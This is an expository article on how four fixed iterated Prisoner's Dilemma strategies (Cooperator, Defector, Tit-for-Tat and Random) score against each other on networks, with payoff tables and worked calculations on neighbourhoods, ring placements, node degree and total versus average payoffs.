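# Cooperator, Defector, Tit-for-Tat and Random Agents on Networks: How Four Fixed Strategies Perform Against Each Other

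## The game, the four strategies and the network

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the two prisoners. It is now the standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties. Much of the research on it concerns a single pair of players or a population in which everyone plays everyone else. On a network, an agent plays only the agents it is connected to, so the success of its strategy depends on who they are.

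Cooperator always cooperates, Defector always defects, Tit-for-Tat copies the other player's last move, and Random chooses its moves at random. Tit-for-Tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Every program in those tournaments played every other, so we can't tell from those wins how Tit-for-Tat does when it plays only a few fixed neighbours.

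### One game and many

Both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are conventionally called the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector. With Axelrod's values, a player earns the following:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
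| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The argument depends only on the order T > R > P > S, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. The sizes of the payoffs matter when the results of many games are added or averaged.

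*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) adds the usual condition for repeated play, that 2R must exceed T + S. Otherwise, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating throughout. The standard payoffs meet this condition, since taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 per game and steady cooperation earns 3.

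When the game is repeated, a player can respond to what the other did earlier. Against Tit-for-Tat, constant defection earns 5 points in the first game and 1 in every later one, while constant cooperation earns 3 each time. After two games both have earned 6 points, and after three, cooperation leads by 9 to 7. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review for physicists by Szabó and Fáth, gives the general threshold: cooperation earns more when the number of games is greater than (T − P)/(R − P), which is 2 under the standard payoffs.

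Perfectly rational players who know which game is the last will defect in it because nothing follows, therefore also in the game before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists usually avoid this "backward induction" by leaving the length open, with some chance after each game that another will follow. Backward induction doesn't affect the four strategies, because each follows the same rule however long the match is. The length only changes how much the opening moves count in the average.

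### Four fixed rules

A Cooperator cooperates in every game and a Defector defects in every game, whatever has happened before. They are the two extremes of the set. In any match, a Cooperator never scores more than its partner, and a Defector never scores less. The Cooperator's score therefore measures what cooperation earns without any protection, and the Defector's measures how much a strategy can gain by exploiting its partners.

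Tit-for-Tat cooperates in its first game with a partner and afterwards plays whatever that partner played in their previous game. It is the only one of the four strategies whose moves depend on what others do, and it is about the simplest way to reward and punish them. In the original Fortran code, which Knight and colleagues restored to working order, a single line implements the strategy by setting the next move equal to the opponent's last.

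Random cooperates with probability one half in every game. Axelrod entered such a program in his tournaments as a baseline, and it serves the same purpose on a network by showing what an agent earns without a plan. Tit-for-Tat copies Random's previous move, but this doesn't help it match Random's next move, because the two are independent.

These four strategies are often used together. NetLogo's *Prisoner's Dilemma N-Person Iterated*, a teaching model in which agents move around and play whomever they meet, includes them among its options. Kejriwal and Luo (2025), in *Modeling Inequality in Complex Networks of Strategic Agents using Iterative Game-Theoretic Transactions*, placed the same four on the nodes of real social networks. The set omits many other strategies, such as those that occasionally forgive a defection and those that never do, so the "best" strategy in such a simulation is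 only the best of these four.

### Nodes, edges and a round of play

A network consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Each node holds one agent, which plays only with its neighbours, the agents joined to it by an edge. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours. On a square lattice, all agents have the same degree, typically four or eight. Many real networks instead have a large number of agents with low degree and a few with very high degree. The placement, meaning which strategy sits on which node, can therefore make a difference.

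In each round of a simulation, the program first selects which agents play each other. Both agents in a pair then choose a move without knowing the other's choice. The program adds each agent's payoff from the table above to its score. Finally, it records the moves in memory so that a Tit-for-Tat agent has its partner's latest move when the two meet again.

Models differ most in how they decide who plays. In the model that the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992, every agent plays all its neighbours in every round. Kejriwal and Luo instead go through the agents one by one and draw a single neighbour at random for each. In a star, where four outer agents are connected only to a central agent, Nowak and May's rule gives the centre four games a round and each outer agent one. Kejriwal and Luo's rule gives the centre five, because it draws one partner itself and all four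 outer agents must draw it. Each outer agent plays 1.25 games on average. In general, an agent can expect one game from its own draw plus, for each neighbour, one divided by that neighbour's degree, so it plays more games than others of the same degree if its neighbours have fewer partners.

On a network, Tit-for-Tat has several partners, so the modeller must also decide what counts as a partner's last move. In the NetLogo model, an agent keeps a separate record for each partner. Kejriwal and Luo let it copy the partner's latest move against anyone. The calculations below assume separate records, which are closer to the rule that won the tournaments.

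### Strategies that stay and strategies that spread

In Kejriwal and Luo's simulations, each agent keeps the strategy it starts with. Many other models add a fifth step, in which agents look at how their neighbours have done and may switch to a more successful strategy. In Nowak and May's model, as Szabó and Fáth describe it, each agent adds up its payoffs from all its neighbours, compares the total with its neighbours' totals, and adopts the strategy of whichever agent scored highest, itself included. Biologists can interpret this step as reproduction and social scientists as learning. Some models use one network for playing and another for learning, so an agent may learn from agents it doesn't play with.

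This kind of imitation differs from Tit-for-Tat, which copies only a move. A Tit-for-Tat agent next to a Defector will defect against it in the following game, but it remains a Tit-for-Tat agent and goes on cooperating with its other neighbours. An agent that imitates a successful Defector becomes a Defector towards all its neighbours.

Results for fixed strategies cannot be assumed to hold when agents imitate each other. A fixed Cooperator among Defectors keeps losing for the whole run, and the Defectors keep exploiting it. When agents imitate, that Cooperator soon becomes a Defector, and its neighbours, with nobody left to exploit, earn 1 point a game from each other. A high score at one position on the network is evidence that a strategy does well there with those neighbours, but a strategy changes its neighbours as it spreads. Imitation also cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays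 any more, a limit that fixed assignment does not have.

### Ways of doing well

How success is measured can decide which strategy wins. In a row of three agents, for example, a Tit-for-Tat agent sits between a Defector and a Cooperator, and each pair of neighbours plays once a round for ten rounds. Tit-for-Tat loses the first game to the Defector, and both defect in the remaining nine. Tit-for-Tat and the Cooperator cooperate in all ten of their games.

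| Agent | Games | Total payoff | Average payoff | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 10 | 14 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 20 | 39 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Cooperator | 10 | 30 | 3.00 | 0 |

Tit-for-Tat has the highest total payoff, the Cooperator has the highest average, and only the Defector has scored more than a partner. Total and average give the same ranking in a tournament where everyone plays the same number of games. On a network the rankings can differ, because no standard payoff is negative and an agent with more neighbours collects payoffs more often. The average payoff, which the NetLogo model reports, removes this advantage and is therefore a better measure of a strategy's quality. The total is more useful for identifying which agents accumulate the most payoff.

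The choice between totals and averages also affects how strategies spread by imitation. If the three agents copy the strategy with the highest total they can see, the Defector and the Cooperator both switch to Tit-for-Tat. If they go by averages, the Defector switches to Tit-for-Tat and the Tit-for-Tat agent in the middle becomes a Cooperator.

Staying solvent is a different kind of measure, and it makes sense only where an agent can lose something. In Kejriwal and Luo's model, each agent starts with a balance of 100. Mutual cooperation normally adds 1 to each balance, mutual defection takes 2 from each, and a lone defector takes 3 from its partner. These payoffs still satisfy both conditions for the dilemma. An agent whose balance reaches zero plays no more games, so a Defector can beat all its partners and still run out of agents to play. A Cooperator whose partners always defect is out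 after 34 games, and two Defectors with no other neighbours bankrupt each other in 50.

### Why Tit-for-Tat never wins a match

The zero in the last column of Tit-for-Tat's row is not specific to this example. In the match below, Tit-for-Tat plays a partner that mixes cooperation (C) and defection (D).

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | D | C | D | C |
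| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | D | D | C | D |
| Partner's lead | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The partner takes a 5-point lead over Tit-for-Tat whenever it defects after having cooperated. To do so again, it must first cooperate in a game where Tit-for-Tat is still defecting, and Tit-for-Tat wins the 5 points back. Tit-for-Tat never wins back more than it lost, because it defects only in response to a defection.

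Let d(t) be 1 if the partner defects in game t and 0 if it cooperates, with d(0) = 0 because Tit-for-Tat starts by cooperating. Tit-for-Tat defects in game t exactly when d(t − 1) = 1, so the partner's lead changes in that game by (T − S) × [d(t) − d(t − 1)]. When these changes are summed over n games, all the terms cancel except (T − S) × d(n). The partner therefore finishes 5 points ahead if it defected in the last game and level if it did not.

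Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove the corresponding upper bound for every symmetric game with two players and two moves. Even an opponent who knows what Tit-for-Tat will do can get ahead by no more than the largest payoff difference of a single game. They therefore call the rule "essentially unbeatable". *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) shows that Tit-for-Tat forces the two long-run average payoffs to be equal, so it can never win either. On a network, this holds only if the agent keeps a separate record for each neighbour. If it punishes a neighbour for defecting against somebody else, it may gain 5 points without having lost any to that neighbour.

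A tie can be a good or a poor result, however. Tit-for-Tat ties with a Cooperator or another Tit-for-Tat agent at 3 points each per game, or 30 each over ten games, while the Defector in the example won its match with only 14. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-ranked the 15 programs in Axelrod's first tournament by matches won. Tit-for-Tat, which had come first on points, came last with no wins.

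## What each strategy earns from each opponent

An agent earns T, R, P or S in every game, so its average payoff in a match is the sum of these four values, each weighted by how often it occurs. A Cooperator playing Random, for example, gets R in about half its games and S in the rest, which averages 1.5. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) uses the same weighted sum for strategies that remember one game, and points out that the weights do not depend on the payoff values.

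Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, describe a general way to find the weights. They write each strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous game. Cooperator is (1, 1, 1, 1), Defector is (0, 0, 0, 0) and Tit-for-Tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), and in the same notation Random is four halves. Two such lists fix the chance of moving from any outcome to any other, and the long-run weights follow. For the four strategies here, the weights are simple enough to find by hand. Under the standard payoffs, the strategy in each row earns the following per game in a very long match:

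| | against Cooperator | against Defector | against Tit-for-Tat | against Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |
| **Random** | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

### Pairings without Tit-for-Tat

When Cooperators and Defectors play each other, every game is the same, and the payoff comes straight from the table for a single game.

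Random cooperates half the time. Against it, a Cooperator earns 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5, and a Defector earns 5 or 1, for an average of 3. Random averages 4 against a Cooperator, earning 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects. Against a Defector it earns 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. Two Random agents produce all four outcomes equally often, so each averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25.

### Pairings with Tit-for-Tat

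Tit-for-Tat earns 3 a game against a Cooperator or another Tit-for-Tat agent, but two Tit-for-Tat agents earn this only because both start by cooperating. If both started by defecting, they would keep defecting forever and earn 1 a game. If only one did, they would take turns exploiting each other. A single mistaken move can also end their mutual cooperation.

Against a Defector, Tit-for-Tat's one bad game disappears from the average as the match gets longer, so both strategies approach 1.

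Tit-for-Tat earns 2.25 against Random, although it responds to Random's moves, because each of those moves is independent of the one before. Tit-for-Tat cooperates after half of Random's moves and defects after the other half, and in both cases Random is equally likely to cooperate or defect in the next game. The four outcomes are again equally common, as they would be if Tit-for-Tat chose its moves at random.

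Of the four strategies, the Defector earns the most against Random. Each time an agent cooperates with Random instead of defecting, it gives up 2 points if Random cooperates and 1 point if Random defects, or 1.5 on average. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in half its games against Random, so it earns 0.75 points less per game than the Defector.

### Short matches

The long-run figures leave out the effect of Tit-for-Tat's opening move. In a match of n games against a Defector, Tit-for-Tat gets 0 in the first game and 1 in each of the remaining n − 1, for an average of 1 − 1/n. The Defector gets 5 in the first game and 1 in each game afterwards, for an average of 1 + 4/n. Against Random, Tit-for-Tat's expected payoff in the first game is 1.5 and Random's is 4. From the second game on, both have an expected payoff of 2.25 per game.

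| | Average over n games | n = 5 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat against Defector | 1 − 1/n | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| Defector against Tit-for-Tat | 1 + 4/n | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| Tit-for-Tat against Random | 2.25 − 0.75/n | 2.10 | 2.246 |
| Random against Tit-for-Tat | 2.25 + 1.75/n | 2.60 | 2.259 |

The other pairings need no correction. The formulas for the first two rows match results from Axelrod-Python, a software library for running such tournaments. In its tutorial *Access tournament results*, Tit-for-Tat averages 0.9 and Defector averages 1.4 in ten-game matches against each other.

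The same formulas also work for matches of uncertain length. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, weight each later game by the probability that the match gets that far. If another game follows with probability δ, the expected length is 1/(1 − δ), and replacing n with this length gives the right averages for Tit-for-Tat and Defector.

Matches in Axelrod's first tournament lasted 200 games. By the formulas, Tit-for-Tat should have scored about 449 points against Random, and Random about 452. The score table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint lists 441 and 442. Chance could easily explain the shortfall, since the total for a single match has a standard deviation of about 15 points. Random scored 450 against a copy of itself, exactly the expected 200 times 2.25.

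### An equal mix of opponents

Suppose an agent meets all four strategies equally often. Its average payoff is then the average of its row in the first table:

| Strategy | Average against an equal mix |
|---|---|
| Defector | 2.50 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 2.31 |
| Random | 2.25 |
| Cooperator | 1.88 |

Defector wins, and half of its total comes from Cooperators. Tit-for-Tat is second, just ahead of Random, but falls behind Random in short matches. With five games per match, Defector averages 2.70, Random 2.34 and Tit-for-Tat 2.23. Tit-for-Tat needs more than 14 games with each partner to overtake Random, because its opening cooperation loses it points against both Defector and Random, while Random gains points from it.

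Removing the Cooperators changes the order. In an equal mix of the other three strategies, Tit-for-Tat averages 2.08, and Defector and Random both average 1.67. A Defector does well only against agents it can exploit, and it can exploit Tit-for-Tat only once. For a less even mix of neighbours, an agent's average comes from the same sixteen payoffs, weighted differently.

### The same mix with other payoffs

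Grim, Au and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Robustness in Cooperation and Prejudice Reduction*, could find no theory that justifies the special place of the values 5, 3, 1 and 0. Researchers nevertheless often treat results for these values as results for the Prisoner's Dilemma in general. The payoffs of Kejriwal and Luo, who also assigned each strategy to a quarter of the nodes in their baseline experiment, are a useful comparison. They are T = 3, R = 1, P = −2 and S = −3. With the same weights as before, the long-run payoffs are:

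| | against Cooperator | against Defector | against Tit-for-Tat | against Random | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| **Defector** | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.13 |
| **Random** | 2 | −2.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −0.50 |

Now Tit-for-Tat wins, though narrowly. These figures still assume separate records for each partner, unlike Kejriwal and Luo's own simulations.

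The negative numbers don't affect the ranking as long as everyone plays equally many games. Adding 3 to every payoff turns this table into 6, 4, 1 and 0, and raises all four averages by the same amount. After this shift, T and R are each 1 higher than in the standard payoffs, while P and S are the same. The temptation to defect against a cooperator, T − R, is still 2, and the loss from cooperating against a defector, P − S, is still 1. But the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, R − P, is 3 instead of 2.

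To see why this gap decides the winner, compare what Defector and Tit-for-Tat earn from each opponent:

| Opponent | Defector's lead over Tit-for-Tat | Standard payoffs | Kejriwal and Luo's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | T − R | 2 | 2 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | −(R − P) | −2 | −3 |
| Random | [(T − R) + (P − S)]/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Sum** | | **0.75** | **−0.25** |

Defector gains points by exploiting Cooperators and Random agents, and these gains are the same under both sets of payoffs. It loses points with Tit-for-Tat partners because they end up in mutual defection when they could have had mutual cooperation. Under the standard payoffs, that loss exactly cancels the gain from Cooperators, so the gain from Random agents puts Defector ahead. Under Kejriwal and Luo's payoffs, the loss is 1 point larger and exceeds the two gains combined. With T − R at 2 and P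 − S at 1, Defector loses the lead when R − P rises above 2.75.

Other payoffs can move the result much further the other way. Rapoport and colleagues discuss a version with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50, which produced the least cooperation of the seven versions that Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah studied in the 1960s. With these payoffs, in an equal mix, Defector would average about 18 points a game and Tit-for-Tat would average 0.25.

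Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the effect of payoffs more systematically, using 17 payoff tables. In the simplest version, the players were the eight fixed rules that can depend only on the opponent's last move. These include Cooperator, Defector and Tit-for-Tat, but not Random, because Kretz excluded chance. Defector scored highest in the full field under all 17 tables. Kretz then removed every rule with a below-average score, let the rest play again, and repeated this until there was a winner. If the rules also played against themselves, Tit-for-Tat won whenever T − R was no larger than P − S, and Defector won otherwise.

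By that test, Defector should win under both the standard payoffs and Kejriwal and Luo's. But if all four strategies go through the same elimination under the standard payoffs, the Cooperators drop out first and Tit-for-Tat wins the next round. So the payoffs at which Tit-for-Tat overtakes Defector depend on which other strategies take part.

### Random meetings in the NetLogo model

An equal mix is easiest to picture as a crowd in which any agent can meet any other. NetLogo's *Prisoner's Dilemma N-Person Iterated* works this way, with the standard payoffs. In Wilensky's source code, agents wander until they find a free partner, play one game, then turn round and leave. A Tit-for-Tat agent keeps a separate record for each partner, so when it meets one again, it continues from their last game. There is no network, and over time every agent meets the whole population.

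According to the documentation, always defecting does best against Random but poorly against itself, while Tit-for-Tat does well with itself but poorly with Random. The payoffs calculated above are consistent with this, although "poorly" slightly understates Tit-for-Tat's 2.25 against Random, which is well above the Cooperator's 1.5. The documentation describes Cooperator and Random only by their rules, and leaves comparing whole populations to the user as exercises.

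Most of these exercises have exact answers. In a large population of half Cooperators and half Defectors, Cooperators average 1.5 and Defectors average 3. If Tit-for-Tat replaces the Cooperators, the averages start out the same because Tit-for-Tat cooperates in its first meeting with each Defector. Tit-for-Tat's running average is higher from the third meeting on, and in the long run it averages 2 while Defectors average 1. In a population of only Cooperators and Tit-for-Tat agents, every agent earns 3, so the two strategies can't be told apart by their scores.

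A lecture on the course site Complexity Explorer shows the model running with ten agents of each strategy. At first, Defector has the highest average, followed by Random and then Tit-for-Tat. Later, Defector's average falls and Tit-for-Tat passes it. This seems to contradict the equal-mix result, in which Defector stays ahead however long the agents play.

A fifth strategy, Unforgiving, cooperates with a partner until that partner defects and then defects against it forever. Nearly all early meetings are first meetings, in which Tit-for-Tat and Unforgiving both behave like Cooperators. In an equal mix of the five strategies, Defector averages 3.80 in these first meetings, Random 2.95 and the other three 2.10. Once the agents know each other, Unforgiving averages 2.60, Tit-for-Tat 2.45, Defector 2.20, Cooperator 2.10 and Random 1.90. Adding Unforgiving gives Defector one more kind of partner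 that it can exploit only once, and gives Tit-for-Tat one more that always cooperates with it. With ten agents of each kind, the lead changes after about nine meetings per pair, or some 450 games per agent.

The same five strategies can also produce the opposite result. In Axelrod-Python's introductory example, Defector comes first, followed by Unforgiving (there called Grudger), Tit-for-Tat, Cooperator and Random. The library's scores leave out matches between a strategy and its own copy. This helps Defector, which would earn only 1 point a game against its copy, and hurts Tit-for-Tat and Unforgiving, which would each earn 3 against theirs.

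Small populations have a similar effect, because no agent can play against itself. Under Kejriwal and Luo's payoffs, Tit-for-Tat narrowly leads the four-strategy mix only when there are more than 12 agents of each strategy and everyone plays everyone else. With fewer agents, Defector wins under those payoffs too.

García and Traulsen warn that Tit-for-Tat's success varies greatly with its surroundings, and that a modeller who picks strategies by hand can bias the outcome. Cooperation became somewhat less common when they let evolving populations use every rule based on the opponent's last move, instead of just Cooperator, Defector and Tit-for-Tat.

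## How neighbours and position decide which strategy does best

Defector came first against an equal mix of opponents, but few agents on a network face an equal mix. An agent with two neighbours, for example, can't have one of each of the four kinds. An agent's score therefore depends on its neighbours' strategies. When strategies are fixed and Tit-for-Tat keeps a separate record for each partner, a match along one edge doesn't affect the others, so this dependence is easy to calculate.

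Let c, d, f and q be the shares of an agent's neighbours that are Cooperators, Defectors, Tit-for-Tat agents and Random agents. The four shares add up to 1. If the agent plays all its neighbours equally often, its long-run average under the standard payoffs is the average of its pairwise payoffs, weighted by these shares:

| Strategy | Average payoff per game |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3c + 3f + 1.5q |
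| Defector | 5c + d + f + 3q |
| Tit-for-Tat | 3c + d + 3f + 2.25q |
| Random | 4c + 0.5d + 2.25f + 2.25q |

### The best strategy for a given neighbourhood

Subtracting one row from another shows which of two strategies would earn more on the same node with the same neighbours. Tit-for-Tat's lead over Defector is

(3c + d + 3f + 2.25q) − (5c + d + f + 3q) = 2f − 2c − 0.75q,

so Tit-for-Tat earns more when f > c + 0.375q. The share of Defectors drops out because both strategies earn 1 a game against a Defector.

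Suppose an agent has eight neighbours: three Tit-for-Tat agents, two Cooperators, two Random agents and one Defector. Then f is 0.375 and c + 0.375q is about 0.344, so Tit-for-Tat earns slightly more than Defector, 2.56 against 2.50. If one of the Tit-for-Tat neighbours were a Cooperator instead, Tit-for-Tat would still earn 2.56, but Defector would earn 3.00.

For other payoffs, the condition is

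(R − P)f > (T − R)c + q(T + P − R − S)/4.

These are the same gains and losses as in the equal mix, weighted by the shares of neighbours. With Kejriwal and Luo's payoffs, the condition becomes f > 0.67c + 0.25q, which is easier to meet than with the standard payoffs.

Tit-for-Tat's lead over Cooperator is d + 0.75q, which is never negative. In matches of n games, this lead is multiplied by (1 − 1/n), so Tit-for-Tat does at least as well as Cooperator on any node, in matches of any length. The two tie if all the neighbours are Cooperators or Tit-for-Tat agents.

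An agent scores more with Tit-for-Tat than with Random when 0.5d + 0.75f > c, where c, d and f are the numbers of Cooperators, Defectors and Tit-for-Tat agents among its neighbours. Random does better only if the agent has enough Cooperator neighbours, because it averages 4 points a game against a Cooperator while Tit-for-Tat gets 3.

With only two neighbours, there are ten possible neighbourhoods:

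| Neighbours | Best strategy | Its average | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Cooperators | Defector | 5.00 | Random, 4.00 |
| Cooperator and Random | Defector | 4.00 | Random, 3.13 |
| Cooperator and Defector | Defector | 3.00 | Random, 2.25 |
| Two Random | Defector | 3.00 | Tit-for-Tat and Random, 2.25 |
| Defector and Random | Defector | 2.00 | Tit-for-Tat, 1.63 |
| Two Defectors | Defector and Tit-for-Tat | 1.00 | Random, 0.50 |
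| Tit-for-Tat and Defector | Tit-for-Tat | 2.00 | Cooperator, 1.50 |
| Tit-for-Tat and Random | Tit-for-Tat | 2.63 | Cooperator and Random, 2.25 |
| Two Tit-for-Tat | Tit-for-Tat and Cooperator | 3.00 | Random, 2.25 |
| Tit-for-Tat and Cooperator | Random | 3.13 | the other three, 3.00 |

The last row is unusual because Random does best. Between a Cooperator and a Tit-for-Tat agent, the three deterministic strategies all average 3, and Random beats them. Against the Cooperator, Random earns 4 points, exactly halfway between the payoffs for steady cooperation and steady defection. Against Tit-for-Tat, halfway would be 2, but Random earns 2.25 because its irregular play produces many games in which one side exploits the other. Two such games, one in each direction, give each player T + S = 5, while one game of mutual cooperation and one of mutual defection give each player only R + P = 4.

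### Eight agents in a ring

These comparisons keep the node fixed and change the strategy on it. A simulation usually puts different strategies on different nodes and compares their scores, so a strategy can come first because it is good or because it has good neighbours.

A ring of eight nodes separates the effect of neighbours from that of position. Each strategy has two agents, and every agent plays the agents on either side of it equally often. All agents have the same degree, and only the order of the strategies around the ring changes. The first column of the table below gives that order, with T for Tit-for-Tat and R for Random. The last agent listed is next to the first.

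| Placement | Cooperator | Defector | Tit-for-Tat | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDDRRTT | 2.25 | 2.50 | **2.81** | 1.81 |
| CCTTDDRR | **2.63** | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| CCDDTTRR | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2.31 | **2.69** |
| CDRTCDRT | 1.50 | **4.00** | 2.63 | 1.38 |

Tit-for-Tat's score in the first ring, 2.81, is the mean of its two agents' averages. One agent sits between a Random agent and the other Tit-for-Tat agent, so it averages (2.25 + 3)/2 = 2.625. The other sits between a Tit-for-Tat agent and a Cooperator and averages 3. All the other entries are calculated the same way.

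Each strategy comes first in one ring. The first and third rings are the same except that the Random and Tit-for-Tat pairs have swapped places. In the third ring, Tit-for-Tat scores half a point less because one of its agents is next to a Defector, and Random rises from last place to first because one of its agents is next to a Cooperator.

Cooperator wins in the second ring, even though it can never beat Tit-for-Tat on the same node, because the two strategies are on different nodes. The Tit-for-Tat pair separates the Cooperators from the Defectors on one side, so one of its agents has to play a Defector. If Tit-for-Tat agents took over the Cooperators' two nodes, they would average 2.81 there, compared with the Cooperators' 2.63.

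It is also possible to work out how good and how bad a placement can be for each strategy, and what it earns on average over all placements:

| Strategy | Worst placement | Average over all placements | Best placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.38 | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Defector | 1.00 | 2.71 | 4.50 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 1.31 | 2.21 | 3.00 |
| Random | 0.94 | 2.25 | 3.56 |

Defectors do best in a stretch like CDCDR, where three of their four neighbours are Cooperators, and worst in TDDT, where they cannot exploit any neighbour for long. Tit-for-Tat has the narrowest range and the highest minimum, but not the highest average. Defector's average is higher here than the 2.50 it earned in an equal mix, because only one of the seven other agents is a Defector.

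A single run on a small network is therefore weak evidence of which strategy is better. The modeller has to shuffle the placement many times and average the results, or compare strategies on the same node.

The more neighbours an agent has, the less its score depends on luck. In a large network with equal numbers of the four strategies in random positions, a Defector with one neighbour averages 5, 3 or 1, depending on who that neighbour is. Among Defectors with 25 neighbours, about two in three average between 2.2 and 2.8. But Defector's average lead over Tit-for-Tat in this mix is so small that, even on nodes with 100 neighbours, Tit-for-Tat would still do better about one time in ten.

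### How degree changes the number of games

On the ring, all agents play equally often. On networks where agents differ in degree (their number of neighbours), how often each one plays depends on how the model selects pairs. If every agent plays all its neighbours once a round, it plays as many games as it has neighbours. In Kejriwal and Luo's model, each agent draws one random neighbour per round, so an agent's expected number of games is 1 plus the sum of 1/degree for each of its neighbours.

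Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, approximate the expected number of games an agent plays per round on random networks in which the degrees of neighbours are unrelated. This number is about 1 plus the ratio of the agent's degree to the average degree. An agent of average degree plays about two games a round, and one with ten times the average degree plays about 11.

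In a star with a Cooperator at the centre and one agent of each strategy around it, the central agent plays five games a round and each outer agent plays an average of 1.25.

| Agent | Average payoff | Total per round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the centre | 1.88 | 9.38 |
| Outer Defector | 5.00 | 6.25 |
| Outer Random | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Outer Cooperator | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Outer Tit-for-Tat | 3.00 | 3.75 |

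The central Cooperator has the lowest average of the five agents and the highest total. No outer agent could match that total, since an outer agent that scored 5 points in every game would get only 6.25 points a round.

The random draw also changes how much each neighbour counts towards an agent's average. Two connected agents with degrees k and m play each other 1/k + 1/m times a round on average, because either can pick the other. An agent with two neighbours, one of degree 1 and one of degree 10, plays the first 1.5 times a round and the second 0.6 times, so 71% of its games are with the less connected neighbour. If the agent is a Defector, the less connected neighbour a Cooperator and the other a Defector, its average is 3.86 instead of the 3.00 that equal weights would give. If the two neighbours swap strategies, its average is 2.14. The formulas with c, d, f and q still work if shares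 of games replace shares of neighbours. On a network where all degrees are equal, such as the ring, these shares are the same.

### Why totals depend on the zero point

Another problem with totals is that subtracting the same amount from every payoff can change which of two agents scores higher, which cannot happen with averages. Suppose every agent plays each of its neighbours once a round. A Cooperator with ten Cooperator and ten Defector neighbours totals 30 a round, and a Defector with four Cooperator neighbours totals 20. If we subtract 2 from every payoff, so that T, R, P and S become 3, 1, −1 and −2, the Cooperator's total falls to −10 and the Defector's to 12.

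| | Average | Total | Average after subtracting 2 | Total after subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, 20 neighbours | 1.5 | 30 | −0.5 | −10 |
| Defector, 4 neighbours | 5 | 20 | 3 | 12 |

Subtracting 2 points from every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged, since the payoffs keep their order and the gain from defecting instead of cooperating stays the same. The averages also still differ by 3.5 points. But the Defector now has the higher total, because the Cooperator loses 2 points 20 times and the Defector loses them only four times. In this example, subtracting just over 0.6 from each payoff is enough to put the Defector ahead.

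Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, prove that adding a constant β to every payoff changes the total of an agent with k neighbours by βk. When all agents have the same number of neighbours, their totals change by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. When the number of neighbours varies, the modeller's choice of β helps or harms the well-connected agents relative to the others.

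Kejriwal and Luo's balances are also totals, and their payoffs are mostly negative. In an equal mix, all four strategies lose points on average, so each extra game brings an agent closer to bankruptcy. A Cooperator in that mix loses 0.5 points a game. If its mix of partners stayed the same, it would use up its starting balance of 100 in about 200 games, which would take about 100 rounds at two games a round but only about 18 at 11 games a round. A well-connected position can therefore be a liability under these payoffs, although it is an advantage for any strategy under the standard ones.

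Luthi and colleagues give reasons for using either total or average payoffs. They note that totals reflect a real difference between agents, since people with many contacts have managed to establish and maintain them. In favour of averages, they point out that a person with many contacts has less time for each, and that contacts can take resources to keep up. Maciejewski and colleagues prefer totals for comparing networks. They argue that averaging makes a game with the same outcome worth less to an agent with many neighbours than to one with few, so agents in different positions are in effect playing different games.

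Luthi and colleagues propose a third measure. They subtract the payoff a player could have guaranteed itself from each payoff it received, and add up the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself P by defecting. In the example above, the Cooperator would score 10 and the Defector 16, whatever constant the modeller had added to the payoffs. Well-connected agents still gain more from good games and lose more from bad ones than other agents do, but the added constant no longer helps or hurts them.

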